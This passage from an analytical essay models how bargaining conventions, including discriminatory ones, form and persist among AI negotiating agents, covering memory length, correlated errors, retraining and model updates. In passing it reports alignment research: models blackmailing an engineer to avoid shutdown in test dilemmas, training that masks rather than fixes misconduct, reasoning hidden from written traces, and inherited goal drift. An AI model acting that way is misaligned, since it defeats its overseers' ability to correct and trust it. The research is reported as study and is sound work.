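| Discriminatory convention: light agents ask for 50 | 2/7 | 30 | 8.6 |
| Equal sharing: agents ask for 70 | 2/5 | 50 | 20.0 |
| Equal sharing: agents ask for 30 | 5/7 | 20 | 14.3 |

Equal sharing is still harder to leave, but it is now most likely to end after a long run of agents ask for too little and the other side learns to ask for 70. Hwang and Rey-Bellet find that the long-run outcome is more equal if agents experiment only with demands that would benefit them. This matters for language models because some of the models Affonso tested asked for only about a third of the pie.

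### Why the long run may never come

Axtell and colleagues measured how long a population without tags takes to get from the fractious state to equal sharing. With ten agents and an error rate of 0.1, it took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 opponents and about a million when they remembered 18, so each additional opponent remembered multiplied the wait by about 1.6. The wait is also longer in larger populations, and the fractious run with 100 agents lasted more than a billion periods.

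Classes last even longer. Escapes from them were too rare to study, even with ten agents of each colour, a memory of ten and an error rate of 0.1, which should make escape easy. With the same settings, populations in the fractious state could reach equal sharing in about a thousand periods. In Weisbuch's version, agents make fewer random choices as their habits strengthen, so there is even less reason to expect chance to end the classes.

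Axtell and colleagues call this broken ergodicity. An ergodic system eventually visits all its states, wherever it starts. The bargaining model is ergodic in theory, but a population can stay in one set of states for longer than anyone will observe it. The chance of an escape within a given time is roughly that time divided by the average wait. A person who bargains once a week for 50 years plays about 2,600 games, so if the average wait is a million games, their chance of seeing an escape is about 0.26%.

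Since each agent plays about once per period, we can convert these waits into calendar time.

| Event in the original model | Games per agent | Person bargaining weekly | AI agent bargaining 1,000 times a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes have formed in the run shown | 225 | 4 years | 5 hours |
| Ten agents leave the fractious state, memory of 13 | 100,000 | 1,900 years | 100 days |
| Ten agents leave the fractious state, memory of 18 | 1,000,000 | 19,000 years | 2.7 years |
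| The fractious run with 100 agents is still going | 1,000,000,000 | 19 million years | 2,700 years |

The AI agent goes through every stage 7,000 times faster than the person, so its conventions form and dissolve sooner. Audits, product releases and court cases don't speed up. An agent that its developer updates once a month plays about 30,000 bargaining games between updates, over 100 times as many as the classes in that run took to appear. If it takes a million games for chance to remove a convention, the convention has about a 3 percent chance of disappearing before the next update. A convention can therefore form soon after one update and last until the next. If the developer retrained the agent every five hours, as Cursor does, the agent would play only about 208 games between updates.

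Language models can reach agreement in even fewer games. The classical simulation of the naming game takes a median of 2,076 interactions to agree on a name. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, the slowest model to reach agreement was twice as fast and the quickest 28 times as fast. In the run where six committed agents overturned a name, all 24 agents had switched within 162 interactions, or about 14 per agent. If each agent played 1,000 games a day, that would take about 20 minutes. This run measures how quickly deliberate pressure works, not how long a convention survives when nobody is trying to change it.

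### Shorter memories and empty ones

The original model keeps memory length fixed, but the developer of a deployed agent can change it by limiting how many past deals go into the prompt, deleting old records or starting each session with an empty memory. At an error rate of 0.1, an opponent picks at random a tenth of the time, and a third of those picks match any given demand, so the chance of a particular wrong demand is 1 in 30. The table shows how memory length affects the binomial probability that an agent's memory holds enough of these mistakes to change its reply.

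| Opponents remembered | Mistaken 50s that stop a dark agent demanding 70 | Chance | Mistaken 70s that make an agent give up equal sharing | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 96 | 3 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 270 | 5 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 in 28,000 | 9 | 1 in 160 million |

Cutting memory from 20 opponents to five makes a dark agent about 290 times as likely to stop demanding 70. It also makes an agent under equal sharing almost 60,000 times as likely to give way, so equality loses much of its advantage. A developer that shortens its agents' memories therefore makes every convention more fragile.

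Experiments with language models also suggest that long memories create inertia. In the naming game that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran on networks, agents with longer memories were still using more rival letters at the end. In the well-mixed networks, agents that remembered two games matched their partners 99.6 percent of the time in the last 50 rounds, compared with 85.2 percent for agents that remembered ten.

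In the model, erasing agents' memories ends a convention only if both groups lose their memories together. Suppose a company erases the memories of all the light agents, and they start again by asking dark agents for half. Those first deals fail because the dark agents still demand 70. A light agent whose only memory is a demand of 70 does best to ask for 30, so it returns to the convention after one game. By then the average dark agent has met only one demand for half, and it needs six to change its reply. The convention also survives if the company erases only the dark agents' memories. The first light agent that each of them meets asks for 30, and the best reply to a single demand of 30 is 70.

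If both groups lose their memories at once and both start by asking for half, their deals succeed and equal sharing becomes the convention. Language models might not relearn the old convention after one failed deal, particularly if they habitually ask for half. But the Llama 3.1 agents in the naming game nearly always changed letters after a failed first game, so one failure can be enough to make a model change its choice.

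### Mistakes that happen together

The probabilities in the table assume that agents make mistakes independently. It takes at least 15 of the 50 light agents asking for 50 to make dark agents back down. At an error rate of 0.1, the chance that this many do so by mistake in the same round is about 1 in 19 billion, and the mistakes would also have to continue for several rounds to fill the dark agents' memories.

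Copies of one model don't make mistakes independently. If a marketplace reworded its messages, every copy might start asking for half that same afternoon. Each dark agent would change its reply after only six such deals, which take less than ten minutes at 1,000 deals a day.

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The paper suggests that the companies train on overlapping text and use similar methods. Some questions may also have appeared in the training data.

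*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what one would expect from independent models. If some questions are harder than others, two unrelated models will fail on the same ones. This matters when asking whether the models influence or resemble each other, but less for the bargaining model, where mistakes that coincide can overturn a convention regardless of why they coincide. The greater weakness of this evidence is that it concerns forecasts rather than demands in a negotiation.

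Models from different companies also respond similarly to the same history. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave two other models 240 histories from their Gemini agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini did so 94 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. A market that shows many agents the same records could therefore shift all their choices at once, even if the agents come from rival developers.

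Mistakes with a common cause need not favour equal sharing. When mistakes are independent, equal sharing wins in the long run because it takes nine mistakes to upset it and only six to upset an unequal convention. Nine independent mistakes are much rarer than six. But if a fault makes every dark agent demand 70 for an hour, the ninth such demand comes only minutes after the sixth. Which convention survives then depends on whether faults push agents towards high or low demands, which cannot be determined from a proof that assumes independent errors.

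### What retraining on past deals preserves

A developer can use an update to deliberately change many agents at once, for example by making all its agents insist on half. But it can also pass on the old convention without meaning to, especially if it trains the next version on records of past deals.

In 1,000 deals where light agents face an established discriminatory convention, again with an error rate of 0.1, about 933 of their demands are for 30, 33 for 50 and 33 for 70. Nearly all the higher demands fail, so if the company keeps only the successful deals as training examples, 99.6 percent of them show a light agent asking for 30. Training on these examples could turn a reply that the agent worked out from its memory into a habit stored in its weights, and the habit would remain after the company erased the memory.

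It is uncertain how strong that habit would be. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well Claude models learn from examples of good conduct. Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the assistant always behaved well, but misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

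Records of deals mostly show what an agent asked for and whether the deal succeeded. They seldom give a reason for treating one group differently, so an agent trained on them may learn the convention less thoroughly than the 99.6 percent figure suggests. If a company used transcripts that gave no reason to train its agent to ask for half, the agent might also learn to do so less thoroughly.

Other training data may affect what an agent learns from such examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values, then on identical examples, and the models could end up with different values. An agent that had read many accounts of one group customarily deferring to another might therefore learn a different lesson from the same fair deals.

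### Whether a correction reaches beyond the test

Suppose a company discovers that its agents accept 30 from a rival's agents and retrains them to ask for half. The retraining may work in the test that revealed the problem but fail when the rival's name appears in a different format, or when the agents negotiate over delivery times instead of prices.

Kutasov and colleagues found this kind of gap. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misconduct on the test but did not reduce it in separate audits of the model's behaviour. They warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it. They also tried training on conversations in which Claude advised users who faced dilemmas of their own. Three million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of scenes resembling the test, and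 also improved the results of a broader audit.

Training on more general material also helped. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), combined with stories about admirable AI characters, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though they did not target blackmail. By analogy, teaching an agent why it should treat counterparts in the same position alike could work across more tags and markets than training it on how to treat one named rival.

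The analogy has a serious weakness, however. The improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but in settings meant to make the model less harmful, whereas a company that trains negotiators on profit rewards profit. Against dark agents that nearly always demand 70, a light agent earns 30 by asking for 30 and about 3 on average by asking for 50, so training on profit would push it back towards asking for 30. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning bad behaviour in training that encourages it.

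Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about training in general. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A rival's name might therefore affect the price an agent demands without appearing in the agent's written reasoning. A company could better check for this by changing the name and comparing the agent's demands.

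Corrections can generalize when researchers know what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery, for which public tests already existed. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A company could therefore plausibly train away a discriminatory convention, provided somebody has noticed it and built a range of tests for it.

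### Memory that outlives an update

A company that replaces a model may keep the old model's records because they contain useful information about customers and suppliers. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, show how such records can influence the new model. They had an older model, GPT-4o mini, run a simulated investment fund for 30 steps. Its instructions were to maximise profit, but messages during the task pressed it to favour stocks of low-emission companies, and it gradually did so. Newer models kept pursuing profit when they ran the fund from the start.

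The newer models did worse when they continued from GPT-4o mini's history for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o mini's drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to maximising profit, though only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the variations of the experiment. Each condition in the trading simulation had ten runs. Results from a second simulation, set in an emergency room, suggest that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the task.

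Another test resembles what happens when a company changes its agent's instructions without clearing the record. After 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Sonnet with extended reasoning usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

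Unlike the fund managers, who were wrong to follow the old record, a light agent that reads 20 past demands of 70 is right to ask for 30, because that is still its best reply. A more capable model could therefore preserve the convention even if it ignored every irrelevant habit in its predecessor's history. To change its behaviour, a company would have to remove or relabel the records, or instruct the agent to accept failed deals for a while.

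### Updates that arrive at different times

The agents in one market may come from many developers, which release updates on different dates. Suppose five companies each run a fifth of the light agents, and each company's update makes its agents ask for half. After the first update, only 20 percent of light agents ask for half, less than the 29 percent needed to make dark agents switch. If a second company's agents ask for half at the same time, the share reaches 40 percent, and dark agents do better by switching.

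Whether the two companies must act together depends on how long the first correction lasts. If the first company's agents learn from failed deals to ask for 30 again, a second update a month later gains nothing from the first, and all five companies could update in turn without changing the convention. If the first company has fixed the demand for half firmly in its agents' weights, the second update adds to the first. But during the month between updates, the first company's users lose 30 points on nearly every deal with a dark agent. An agent making 1,000 such deals a day would lose close to 900,000 points, and would need about 45,000 deals to recover them once dark agents start sharing equally.
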